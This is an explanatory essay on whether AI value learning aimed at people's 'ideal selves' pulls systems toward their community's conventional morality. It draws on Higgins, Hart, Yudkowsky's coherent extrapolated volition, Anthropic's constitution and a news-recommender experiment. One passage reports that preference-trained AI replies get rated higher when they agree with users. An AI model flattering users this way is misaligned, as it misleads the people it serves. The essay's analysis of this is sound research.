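# Whether modelling people's ideal selves biases AI value learning toward conventional morality

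## What is an ideal self, and what would it mean for it to bias an AI?

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want or care about from evidence such as their choices, ratings and statements, so that an AI can act on it. The most plentiful evidence is behaviour. If someone regularly buys tea rather than coffee, an observer can infer that they prefer tea. Economists call this a revealed preference. But behaviour also reflects lapses, habits and temptations. Under some proposals, an AI would therefore also learn from people's ideals, such as the person they would like to be or what they say they would ideally want (an ideal preference, as distinct from what they are drawn to).

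Psychologists have studied people's ideals for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and have found a great deal of morality in them. An AI that aims at the person someone would like to be might, as a side effect, aim at the person their community would like them to be. Whether that happens, and whether it would be a fault, depends on several concepts that everyday speech confuses, most of all the self.

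### Five selves

Suppose an engineering firm abroad has offered Nadia a job she has wanted for years, but her mother is ill. Nadia asks an AI assistant to help her plan the coming year and mentions that ideally she would be a more devoted daughter.

Much of the vocabulary for describing what she might mean comes from the psychologist E. Tory Higgins. Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, sorted people's pictures of themselves by what they show and whose view they take. A picture can show the attributes a person has now (the actual self), the attributes someone hopes or wishes the person had (the ideal self), or the attributes someone believes the person has a duty to have (the ought self). The "someone" can be the person themselves or a significant other, such as a parent, spouse or close friend. This makes six combinations. Higgins called the four that involve an ideal or an ought "self-guides",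 because people try to bring their actual selves into line with them. He thought some people may have only oughts to live up to, and others only ideals.

Higgins's scheme counts the hope Nadia's mother has that she will be devoted as an ideal, although it is an ideal from her mother's standpoint. In the ordinary, narrower sense, an ideal self is the person someone would themselves like to be. An assistant that works for Nadia needs this narrower sense. Researchers have not always kept the two apart. Higgins complained that some measures of low self-esteem compared people's actual selves with their own ideals, some with the ideals they believed other people had for them, and some left it unclear whose ideals were at issue. A chatbot that asks a user "who would you ideally be?" also leaves this unclear.

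Ought selves come in both versions too. Nadia may believe that she has a duty to look after her mother, or she may only know that her relatives believe it. Her situation is close to Higgins's own example of a clash between ideal and ought, in which some women wish to be successful professionals while other people believe they ought to be housewives and mothers. Higgins also held that falling short of an ideal tends to bring disappointment and sadness, while falling short of an ought tends to bring fear and restlessness. So the two are distinct in theory, even though the ideal and ought selves that people describe overlap.

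The true self is what people take to be the deepest, most authentic part of a person. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, treats it as a folk concept, something ordinary people believe in whether or not it exists. In one of the paper's examples, an addict wants the drug and also wants to stay sober, and people tend to think that one of these desires is more authentically the addict's own. The true self is supposedly there already, perhaps buried, while the ideal self is someone the person has yet to become. Older writing can mislead on this point, since Strohminger and colleagues list "ideal self" among the many names psychologists have used for the true self.

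Philosophers have added the notion of an idealized self, a hypothetical version of the person with more information, more time or a clearer head. On Peter Railton's well-known account from the 1980s, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual, less informed self to want. Despite the similar name, an idealized self differs greatly from an ideal self. Nadia can easily describe her ideal self, but her idealized self is hypothetical and would not necessarily want her to become like it. For example, a Nadia who knew everything about her mother's illness would have no reason to talk to the doctors, but she might well want the real Nadia to do so.

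In one life the five can come apart like this:

| Self | What it might be for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Actual self | Ambitious and good at her work; phones her mother on Sundays and is often short with her |
| Ideal self | Patient with her mother, and settled in the new job |
| Ought self | The daughter who lives nearby and does the caring, as her aunts did |
| True self | According to her oldest friend, a homebody underneath the ambition; according to a colleague, an engineer who has at last stopped living for her family |
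| Idealized self | A Nadia who knows the prognosis and what her mother really wants, and who might advise taking the job and flying home every six weeks |

An assistant aiming at this ideal self would help Nadia with her patience and the move, while one aiming at this ought self would help her write the letter turning the job down.

### What Nadia might have meant

All the assistant has is her sentence, which fits more than one of these selves.

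Nadia may endorse the ideal. To endorse a desire, value or ideal is to approve of it, after thinking it over, as one to live by. This is a stronger attitude than people usually express with "ideally", which they use for things they would like if they took no effort or sacrifice; plenty of people would ideally speak Japanese. Nadia endorses being more devoted if she has thought about what it would take from the rest of her life and still wants to live by it. She can fully endorse an ideal she learned from her mother or in church, since most people's values came from somebody else. She could also have an ideal that she does not endorse, as when someone longs to be thinner but wishes the longing would go away.

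Or Nadia may be reporting what others expect of her, even if she is sincere and none of them are present. Moretti and Higgins's *Own Versus Other Standpoints in Self-Regulation* describes an "inner audience", a person's internal representation of other people's values, goals and standards for them, and contrasts it with how the person represents their own. If Nadia's inner audience is made up of her aunts, "ideally I would be a more devoted daughter" may be an accurate report of what the aunts would say. She might notice this if someone asked her, or she might have lived with the aunts' view for so long that she takes it for her own.

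The moral content may also come from whoever is listening. Nadia did not say what more devotion would involve. Perhaps she meant losing her temper less on the phone. A listener who believes that good daughters stay at home will hear a wish to stay at home, and may conclude that Nadia's devotion reflects her real self while her ambition is a phase. Strohminger and colleagues report that people's judgments about true selves follow their own values. In their account, liberals tend to place homosexual urges in a person's true self, and conservatives tend not to. The listener could be a friend, a worker paid to rate an AI's replies, or the AI itself.

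The words on the screen are the same in each case, so an AI that stores the sentence as a fact about Nadia's ideal self is assuming one of these cases, possibly the wrong one.

### Conventional morality

The expectations of Nadia's aunts are an example of conventional morality, the moral norms that prevail in a community, whether or not they are correct. This definition follows a distinction that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) between positive and critical morality. Positive morality is the moral norms a group actually holds, and critical morality is the standards by which people can judge those norms, along with the group's laws and other institutions. Nayfeld (2025) observes in *Hart et l’équilibre des valeurs* that Hart brought this older distinction back into use.

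Hart needed it for an argument about criminal law. In 1957 Britain's Wolfenden Committee recommended that the law stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin replied that a society may use its criminal law to protect the morality that holds it together. He thought a lawmaker has to find out "not the true belief but the common belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*). Devlin accepted that the common belief could have been different. If English society had been built around polygamy instead of monogamy, the law could rightly have enforced the opposite rule. Stewart (1999), in *Legality and Morality in H.L.A. Hart's Theory of Criminal Law*, recounts that Hart insisted in response that establishing what a majority believes does not put its beliefs beyond criticism. A democrat can give the majority power and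 still say that it is using that power badly.

Conventional morality, then, is what Hart called positive morality, though he used the more familiar term too. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he set the "conventional morality and ideals of particular social groups" beside the criticism of individuals who had seen past the morality of their day. Hart thus grouped ideals with conventional morality. Members of a group can absorb its ideals as well as its rules.

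Conventional norms can be good ones. Most communities have norms against cruelty and cheating, and these hold up well under criticism. But a norm is conventional only relative to some community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* identifies a descriptive sense of "morality", which refers to the code of conduct that an actual group puts forward, and Nadia belongs to several such groups. Her family may think that she should stay, and the engineers she trained with may think that she would be mad to. An AI may also bring in the norms of people she has never met, who wrote its training text or rated its answers. A claim that an AI leans toward conventional morality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which group's morality is meant.

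The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used "conventional" differently, for the middle of his three levels of moral reasoning. At that level, people justify their choices by the approval of others or the need to maintain social order. Kohlberg was classifying reasons, whereas Hart's distinction concerns the standing of norms. If Nadia stays because her aunts would otherwise be ashamed of her, she is reasoning at Kohlberg's conventional level. If she stays because she has worked out a principle about repaying those who cared for her, she is reasoning above it. In both cases she complies with the same norm, which is conventional in Hart's sense.

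### Bias toward convention

Bias here means that the targets an AI estimates for people differ systematically from what those people endorse, in the direction of the prevailing norm. If an AI concludes that Nadia wants to stay near her mother, its conclusion matches her family's norm, but that alone is not bias, because she may want exactly that.

A little arithmetic makes the definition easier to hold on to. Imagine a scale from 0 to 10 for how much weight Nadia's plans should give to caring for her mother. Let *e* be the weight that she endorses, *n* the weight that the prevailing norm prescribes, and *t* the AI's estimate. Then write

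*t* = *e* + *b*(*n* − *e*) + noise,

where the noise averages out to zero over many estimates and *b* measures the pull toward the norm. If *b* is 0 there is no bias, however noisy the individual guesses. If *b* is 1, the AI has on average put the norm in place of the person. Say that Nadia endorses a weight of 4, the norm is 8, and the AI's estimates of her average 6. Then *b* is one half: the AI has moved her halfway to what her community expects. Real ideals do not come on a single agreed scale, so the formula only pins down the meaning of the word.

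If Nadia's cousin endorses a weight of 8, the AI's estimates for the cousin will average 8 whatever the value of *b*. A biased system therefore looks accurate to anyone who already agrees with the norm, and only people who depart from the norm are in a position to notice the pull. The pull can also be toward laxity. A daughter who endorses a weight of 10, more than anyone asks of her, would come out at 9 under the same system. Likewise, an AI might conclude that someone who wants to give away half their income wants to give a more ordinary amount.

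The standard for bias throughout this report is what the person endorses, whether or not it is morally right. Even if Nadia's aunts are right that she ought to stay, an AI that overstates how far she agrees with them is biased about her. Likewise, an AI that correctly reports a selfish ideal its owner endorses is unbiased in this sense, though acting on that ideal may be wrong for other reasons.

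With these terms in place, the worry about ideal selves becomes an argument in four steps:

1. The AI aims at an estimate of the person's ideal self.
2. Ideal selves, or the estimates of them, carry content from prevailing norms beyond what the person endorses.
3. The learning system passes that content on into what the AI does.
4. So the AI presses people toward prevailing norms.

The "or" in step 2 covers two different faults. Nadia's ideal self may already contain her aunts' expectations, unendorsed, in which case even a perfect estimate of it would include them. Or her ideal self may be entirely her own, and the norm is introduced when somebody else estimates it. Better measurement would fix only the second fault. Step 3 is a claim about engineering. A system could in principle detect the surplus and discount it, so the argument holds only if the system doesn't do this, or doesn't do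 it enough.

In the conclusion, "presses" includes influence much weaker than coercion. Nadia's assistant might list local vacancies above the foreign one, offer to draft a polite refusal, or remind her each Sunday of what she said about devotion. She could ignore all of this, but other users would be getting similar nudges toward the same norm, and those who depart from it would get the most. Stewart quotes Hart's fear that criminal punishment could "freeze into immobility the morality dominant at a particular time". A planning assistant's influence is much gentler than punishment, but it is more frequent and concerns smaller matters.

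## Which AI proposals and systems aim at an ideal self?

The argument above begins with an AI that aims at an estimate of someone's ideal self, but few systems do this outright. Many researchers and companies want AI to look beyond what people do. Some want it to aim at the choices a person would make with better information, some at the person's own ideals, and others at standards that suit everybody. A community's norms can influence any of these targets, though some more easily than others.

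### What behaviour leaves out

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six targets developers could choose for an AI. It could do what a person literally instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, what is objectively good for them, or what it morally ought to do by the standards of the individual or society. The ideal self is not one of the six, though several are close to it.

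An AI that relies on revealed preference can observe the data for itself without waiting for instructions, and welfare economists have studied the method thoroughly. But the same behaviour usually fits many different goals. Nadia's Sunday calls to her mother could come from affection, duty or a wish to avoid a scene, and an AI cannot choose between these without assuming something about how Nadia reasons. Behaviour also shows only how people chose in situations they have faced. If Nadia has never had to weigh a job against an ill parent, her past conduct is a poor guide to this decision.

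Gabriel's deeper worry is that people's choices have no obvious authority over what an AI should do. People prefer things that harm them, because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or care far too little about the future. They also have preferences about how others behave, including in their sex lives, and an AI that automatically counted these preferences could restrict other people's freedom. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up in comfort.

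Learning from ideals helps most with the first of these problems. An addict's behaviour suggests a preference for the drug, even though the addict's ideal self may well be sober. Learning from ideals helps much less with adaptation, since people with fewer choices may come to hope for less. A woman who has only ever seen daughters stay at home may never picture herself abroad, even as an ideal.

Aiming at a person's ideal self may even make the problem of other people's preferences worse. An AI guided by Nadia's behaviour will give her aunts' wishes weight only as far as she acts on them, whereas an AI that aims at her ideal self will also act on any of their expectations that are part of that ideal.

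### Better informed, or better people?

After revealed preference, Gabriel considers what a person would want if they were rational and informed. The paper's abstract calls these "ideal preferences", which is confusing because the idealized self who holds them need not be any nicer than the actual person. Gabriel takes from Hume the point that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including harm to themselves or others. A spiteful man who learns more about his neighbour, for example, may only become better at hurting him.

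Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed to idealize character as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was asking what goal to give a superintelligent AI. His explanation begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his "volition" is box B. For harder questions, the AI would have to work out what people would want after a series of changes to them:

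| If we... | What changes | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | Knowledge | Fred learns where the diamond is |
| thought faster | Reasoning | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Character | Fred loses a hatred that he wishes he did not have |
| had grown up farther together | Social experience | People develop in one another's company instead of alone in a padded cell |

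Only the change of character involves an ideal self in the psychological sense. More knowledge and faster thought produce an idealized self, and the last row describes a hypothetical community. Other clauses cover how the AI should combine different people's volitions and which of a person's desires it should count.

Yudkowsky illustrates the character clause with the example of Fred, who has decided to murder a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

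He sums up the clause by distinguishing "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were. The clause would also apply to someone who wishes to be more ruthless, or to need other people less, but "humane" suggests that people tend to wish they were kinder. Fred's example makes this assumption easy to miss, since almost every reader shares his ideal of not hating.

Fred got part of that ideal from his neighbours, because celestial beings belong to the worldview of the imaginary islands where he lives. Yudkowsky has the AI check what would happen if Fred found out that celestial beings are a myth, and it finds that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even then. This check offers some protection against borrowed ideals because it catches those that depend on a false belief. But an ideal that depends only on what the neighbours expect could persist however much Fred learned.

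Another clause in Yudkowsky's proposal might exclude Nadia's concern for her aunts' approval. He wanted the AI to count only the desires that a person would want it to count, which is close to what endorsement means here. If Nadia wishes she didn't care so much about her aunts' approval, the AI should leave that concern out when it works out what she wants.

Yudkowsky did not mean to preserve prevailing norms. He pointed out that slavery had once seemed normal and harmless, and he wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find which of today's practices will seem as bad as slavery does now. But he also wanted it to act on volitions that many people share, though a strong and settled wish among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 percent. An ideal that hardly anyone shares would still have little influence, unless other people wanted to leave room for it.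 Yudkowsky hoped they would. He thought humanity's combined volition should choose a few background rules and not optimise the details of individual lives, so Nadia would still have to plan her own year.

Yudkowsky recommended much more caution when one person is helping another. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people guess badly about each other and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thought that different precautions apply to a superintelligence. An assistant that knows Nadia from a few conversations is much more like the friend.

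*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains a modest form of this reasoning. It describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic trains them partly on it. The January 2026 edition lists several things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone: their immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards for an answer, autonomy and wellbeing, which includes long-term flourishing. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The situation is different if they have said that they want to improve their own skills.

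So Claude has to infer two different things. One is what a user would endorse on reflection, which is hypothetical and belongs to an idealized self. The other is the user's ideal self, which the user describes when stating a wish such as becoming a better programmer. Anthropic treats that wish as evidence about which sort of help is in the user's interest, and for programming this seems safe enough. It would be easy to read too much into a wish like Nadia's. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what someone "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. An assistant that followed this advice would ask Nadia what she meant by "devoted" before making plans based on the word.

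### A recommender that learned ideals

The clearest example of a working system that aims at people's ideals is a news article recommender built by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) and described in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They built it in response to social media platforms that maximise clicks, likes and shares. They argued that such platforms show people what they find hard to resist, though they might ideally want something else.

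The researchers first collected data on both actual and ideal preferences by having 898 people rate 52 posts of news articles on 100-point scales. For each post, participants rated how likely they were to read the article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to.

The researchers then set aside ten articles, chosen for the size of the gap between actual and ideal ratings. For each of the ten, they trained two random forests, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. One forest predicted how much a person would actually want to read the article, and the other predicted how much they would ideally want to. Both used the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles.

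The predictions missed by about 25 points out of 100 on average. Still, the article that a model ranked first was among the participant's own top three of the ten at least 55 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent by chance.

In the main study, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the ten remaining articles. Depending on their group, they got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so that the later ratings would not come only from willing readers.

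Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. To compare the two, the researchers used the 2,504 people for whom the models would have picked different articles. For many others, the article they would actually want most was also the one they would ideally want most.

| Measure | Actual-preference recommendation | Ideal-preference recommendation |
|---|---|---|
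| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All the figures except clicks and payment are averages on seven-point scales. People who got the ideal recommendation clicked less and enjoyed the article less, but felt it had done them more good. The researchers preregistered eleven predictions, and ten were correct. The incorrect one was that people given actual-preference articles would report being more likely to read similar ones in future.

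The result is good evidence that people's stated ideals contain information that their clicks don't. It is harder to tell whether those ideals reflect people's own values. For example, the ideal model was more likely than the actual one to recommend an article of personal finance tips over one about a paternity scandal. Readers may have wanted to get better with money, or they may have answered according to what they felt sensible adults read. That feeling might also lead them to report that the finance article left them better off and was a good use of their time. The question "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" doesn't specify whose ideals it means, which is the fault that Higgins found in older measures of self-esteem. Because nobody asked participants whether they endorsed these ideals, the experiment cannot show whether their answers were pulled toward a norm, or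 how strongly.

Before recommending an article in the main study, the researchers asked participants only what they were likely to read or save, not what their ideals were. The models then used patterns from the 898 people in the first study to predict ideals from these answers. A new user's predicted ideal is therefore a guess based on what other people with similar reading habits said they would ideally want. This works well for someone whose ideals are typical of readers like them, but it would miss the unusual ideals of someone with ordinary reading habits.

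If ideals came mostly from shared norms, people's ideal ratings should differ less from one another than their actual ratings do. Khambatta and colleagues do not make that comparison in their paper, although they have posted their data, but there is a hint in their published figures. They compared personalised picks with giving everyone the article with the highest average rating. Personalising raised the average actual rating by 6.62 points, from 52.47 to 59.10, but raised the average ideal rating by only 3.17, from 65.14 to 68.31. A single article for everyone thus came closer to satisfying people's ideals than their actual wants.

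That would be expected if ideals were more alike, but there are other explanations. The ideal ratings started higher, which left less room for improvement, and the forests may have been worse at telling people's ideals apart. Participants also disagreed almost as much about the group's ideal favourite as about its actual favourite. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread, was 34.42 for the article with the highest average actual rating and 33.47 for the one with the highest average ideal rating. On these figures, the case that ideals were more uniform is weak.

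Khambatta and colleagues see the system as a defence against uniformity. They object that most nudges, such as schemes to encourage saving for retirement, treat everybody alike and need a designer to decide what is best, whereas an AI could learn each person's "own unique ideals". By the end of their discussion, they hope for recommendations that match "who they ideally want to be". That goes well beyond ratings of ten articles, because an ideal preference for the finance tips might reflect a wish to be a prudent person or only a wish to pay off a credit card.

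Some participants declined the recommended article and then had to read it anyway. Among them, those given an ideal recommendation said they were more likely to read similar articles in future than those given an actual one. The researchers had not predicted this, and the two groups may have contained different sorts of people because the type of recommendation affected who declined. If the effect is real, a recommender that aims at people's ideals could gradually change what they choose to read, as well as serve the ideals they already have.

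### The same standards for everyone

An AI that aims at shared standards does not have to guess each user's ideals. The most direct way to do this would be to adopt the morality of the user's community, an option Gabriel considers. A culture's shared ideals help people cooperate and live together, so aligning AI with them may be prudent. The AI would then follow conventional morality by design. Gabriel does not settle on this approach, because whole communities can be mistaken and people disagree about morality, and goes on to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

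In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) are much more worried about prevailing values. They want AI to follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, and argue that training on the combined preferences of many people reproduces the flaws. For example, people say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to AI replies that agree with them.

As an alternative, Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard that applies to every user. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it should give help that works, judged by its results and not by the user's approval. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how it may pursue this objective. The AI may write a persuasive sales pitch, but may not invent a customer testimonial for it. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even if doing so would make patients more likely to take their medicine.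 When no answer satisfies all the constraints, the AI can refuse.

The floor could reflect what people want from an AI or what they want to be themselves. Kazeev and Phan describe it as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter", but their call to action is to build "the AI we wish we were". The two can differ, since someone may want a scrupulously honest accountant without wishing to be that scrupulous. Either way, the floor requires no estimate of any particular person's ideal self, so an AI that followed it could not mistake the aunts' ideals for Nadia's by estimating hers wrongly.

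In many places the floor would work against conventional morality. Kazeev and Phan cite survey data from Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt in which roughly nine in ten respondents said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. An AI that adapted fully to local custom would help users get jobs this way, which would help sustain the custom. Kazeev and Phan see such habits as reasonable responses to bad institutions, not defects of character, much as Sen saw the modest wants of the poor as a response to hardship. They conclude that an AI should not reinforce these habits.

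Critics can reply that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are themselves the values of one culture, the modern West. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from within a tradition, but argue that these standards differ from other cultural values in how one checks whether an AI has met them. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the speaker itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. A view about the proper role of women can't be checked in any such way, so an AI could learn it only by adding up opinions.

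This reply explains how to assess an AI without taking a poll, which is an advantage, but it does not explain why these standards should come before others. One could also measure how often people visit their parents, and that would not settle whether Nadia should stay. Kazeev and Phan add that AI researchers already accept the floor in practice, but this shows only that it is conventional among those researchers. Their better argument is that accurate beliefs, competent help, honesty and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal. They concede that this is less certain for honesty and lawfulness, since even an idealized humanity might approve of some well-meant deceptions.

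The floor also doesn't resolve most of Nadia's problem, because someone can put a career before a parent, or a parent before a career, without any falsehood, incompetence or crime. Kazeev and Phan think there is wide, legitimate disagreement over individualist and collectivist values, and they want AI to adapt to the user when choices depend on them. They call it incompetent to give career advice that assumes individualist values when the user's are collectivist. That is reasonable, but the AI then has to decide which kind of user Nadia is. If it goes by her family background, it will reintroduce the aunts' norm. Kazeev and Phan also suggest that an AI should set out the range of reasonable views on such questions, which would serve Nadia better.

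Anthropic has a similar difficulty, because it wants Claude to serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own notion of what is good for them. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be a good presence in someone's life. They say people commonly regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. People also commonly regard being honest, encouraging "genuine connection" and supporting someone's growth as signs of care.

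These norms are widely held, so to this extent Anthropic does point Claude toward conventional morality. But they mostly concern how to treat a person, not how the person should live, and the norm against moralising would weigh against repeatedly reminding Nadia of her duties. Encouraging connection is less neutral about how she should live, since an assistant could take it as a reason to steer her toward her family, or equally toward friends she might make abroad.

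## How much of a person's ideal self is their own?

To serve Nadia's ideals rather than a standard meant for everyone, an AI needs to know which of her ideals are particular to her. Psychologists can estimate this by comparing a person's ideal self with other people's. Their results depend a good deal on how they ask, because each method brings out a different sort of ideal.

### Four ways to ask

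Free listing is the most open method. In Borchert's (2013) version of Higgins's Selves Questionnaire, programmed for Millisecond, people list ten attributes for each of their actual, ideal and ought selves. The instructions describe ideals as "your ultimate goals for yourself" and oughts as "your normative rules or prescriptions for yourself". People choose their own words, so they can name something nobody else would think of, but they may also write down the first words of praise that come to mind.

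The researcher then uses Roget's Thesaurus to count how many ideal attributes on the lists match the actual ones and how many are their opposites. The score measures how far someone falls short of their ideal but does not record what the ideal was. This may be one reason there is less research on the content of ideal selves than one might expect.

Trait ratings make people easier to compare. Researchers supply a list of traits, and people rate how much of each they would ideally have, often from 1 to 7. But the list limits what an ideal can contain, and people who would never have thought to mention honesty are unlikely to give it a low score when they see it listed. People can also give every trait the top score.

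*Q technique applied to changes in self-concepts and ideal self-concepts* (Eaton, 1957) describes a card sort that John Butler and Gerald Haigh developed at the University of Chicago. They took a hundred statements that clients had made about themselves in counselling and printed them on cards. New clients then sorted the cards into eleven piles, from least to most like themselves. Each pile held a fixed number of cards, so clients had to choose only a few as most like themselves. In a separate sort, they used the same cards to describe their ideal selves.

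Eaton adapted the cards for high school students in California and told them to base the ideal sort on "an ideal person, or themselves as they would like to be". These are different, because a student might think an ideal person would give most of their money away without wanting to do so herself. Students who described an ideal person would probably agree with one another more than students who described who they wanted to be.

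A more recent approach is to ask people about their change goals. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) asked people how much they wanted to have of each of 24 character strengths, such as kindness, bravery and creativity, on a scale from −2 ("much less than I currently am") to 2 ("much more than I currently am"). This method prompts people to think about their shortcomings. A person who prizes honesty and thinks they are already honest will answer 0, as will a person who doesn't care about honesty at all.

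When an assistant asks Nadia who she would ideally be, it is using free listing, and she may well mention devotion. If it instead asks what she would like to work on, she may say her temper or her sleep.

### Subtracting the average

Once many people have rated the same traits, a researcher can split each rating into two parts. Let *x*(*p*, *j*) be person *p*'s ideal rating on trait *j*, *m*(*j*) the group's mean for that trait, and *d*(*p*, *j*) the person's departure from the mean. Then

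*x*(*p*, *j*) = *m*(*j*) + *d*(*p*, *j*).

Suppose the mean ideal for devotion to family is 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Nadia's ideal, averaged over several questions, is 4.8. Her departure from the mean is 4.8 − 6.2 = −1.4. She would still like to be fairly devoted, since 4.8 is above the middle of the scale, but less devoted than the people around her typically want to be.

Over a whole list of traits, the group means make up the shared component of Nadia's ideal profile, and her departures make up the distinctive component. Some invented figures for Nadia and her cousin show how the two can mislead:

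| Trait | Group mean | Nadia's ideal | Her departure | Cousin's ideal | Cousin's departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6.6 | 6.7 | +0.1 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Kind | 6.4 | 6.2 | −0.2 | 6.7 | +0.3 |
| Devoted to family | 6.2 | 4.8 | −1.4 | 6.9 | +0.7 |
| Ambitious | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 | 4.1 | −0.9 |
| Adventurous | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Ruthless | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The cousins want rather different lives. Wherever Nadia differs much from the mean, her cousin differs in the opposite direction, and their distinctive components correlate at −0.97. Yet their raw ideal ratings correlate at 0.67. All of this apparent agreement comes from the shared component. Both cousins, like nearly everybody, would much rather be honest than ruthless, and this outweighs their disagreement about family and ambition. Without the last row, the correlation between their raw ratings falls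 to 0.28.

Because of the same effect, an AI that knew nothing about Nadia could guess the group mean for every trait, and its guesses would correlate with her real ideals at 0.87 even though they would miss everything that sets her apart.

The effect is large in real data about actual selves. *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* compares people's descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by their mothers and friends. The correlation with mothers' descriptions was 0.47 overall and 0.29 for the distinctive component. For friends, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.23. Some of what a mother seems to know about her child is therefore knowledge of people in general.

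Researchers must also decide whose average to subtract. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, studied the actual personalities of 4,115 people from four European samples. Before comparing profiles, they replaced each rating with its distance from the average. In the Czech and Estonian samples, they used separate averages for younger women, older women, younger men and older men. This removes anything that most members of one of these groups have in common. Nadia's −1.4 for devotion is likewise relative to a group. Other engineers of her age might average 4.8, in which case she wouldn't be distinctive among them at all, while her aunts might average 6.9. (Averages also differ from country to country.)

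Some people also rate everything lower than others do. If Nadia's ratings averaged half a point below the mean, only −0.9 of her −1.4 would be specific to family. Her departures in the table add up to zero, so this isn't a problem.

The subtraction shows where Nadia differs from others, but it doesn't show which ideals she endorses, so we can't conclude from it that the distinctive component is her own and the shared component belongs to her community. She may fully endorse an ideal that all her neighbours share. Someone who grew up in a small, strict sect might have ideals that look highly distinctive next to the national average but come entirely from the sect.

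The distinctive component also contains errors, such as careless answers and misread questions. Asking people again later helps check whether it is more than noise. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* does this for the qualities people want in a partner. Over 13 years, people's profiles of an ideal partner correlated with their own earlier profiles at 0.73, and at 0.53 after the researchers removed what was typical of everyone. If ideals for oneself are like ideals for a partner, their distinctive component can last for many years.

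Even a lasting departure may reflect someone's actual self more than their hopes. In *Self Ratings, Level of Ideal-Self Ratings, and Defensiveness* (1965), people who rated themselves higher also tended to state higher ideals, and those ideals were related, though more weakly, to a measure of rationalization. Nadia's 4.8 might be her considered view of how much a daughter should give, or she might have lowered her ideal because she is often short with her mother on the phone and has stopped expecting to do better.

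### How alike are people's ideals?

Few published figures show how similar different people's ideal selves are, and good recent ones are lacking. The early card-sort studies were mainly designed to compare each person's ideal with the same person's actual self. Butler and Haigh wanted to know whether counselling narrowed the gap between the two, and Eaton wanted to know whether a class on family life did. A correlation between two sorts by one student cannot show whether that student's ideal resembles a classmate's.

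*A Q-Study in Role Identification Using a Sample of Advertising Photographs* (Koch-Weser, 1961) compared ideals between people. Fifteen married couples sorted pictures of people from magazine advertisements, once by how well they matched the participant's actual way of life and once by how well they matched the ideal one. Koch-Weser grouped participants who sorted the pictures similarly and found six types of actual self and six of ideal self. Thirty people should not have produced six types of ideal self if their ideals were almost wholly shared. But the sample was tiny, and participants tended to choose pictures of people of their own sex and age, which would create several types by itself.

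Free listing gives a different impression. Scott, Rossell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of self in auditory verbal hallucinations*, asked 86 people in Melbourne to list five traits each for their ideal and ought selves. "Kind" was the most common answer for both, with 22 mentions for the ideal self and 18 for the ought self. These were the next most common:

| Ideal self | Mentions | Ought self | Mentions |
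|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 17 | Intelligent | 12 |
| Creative | 14 | Trustworthy | 11 |
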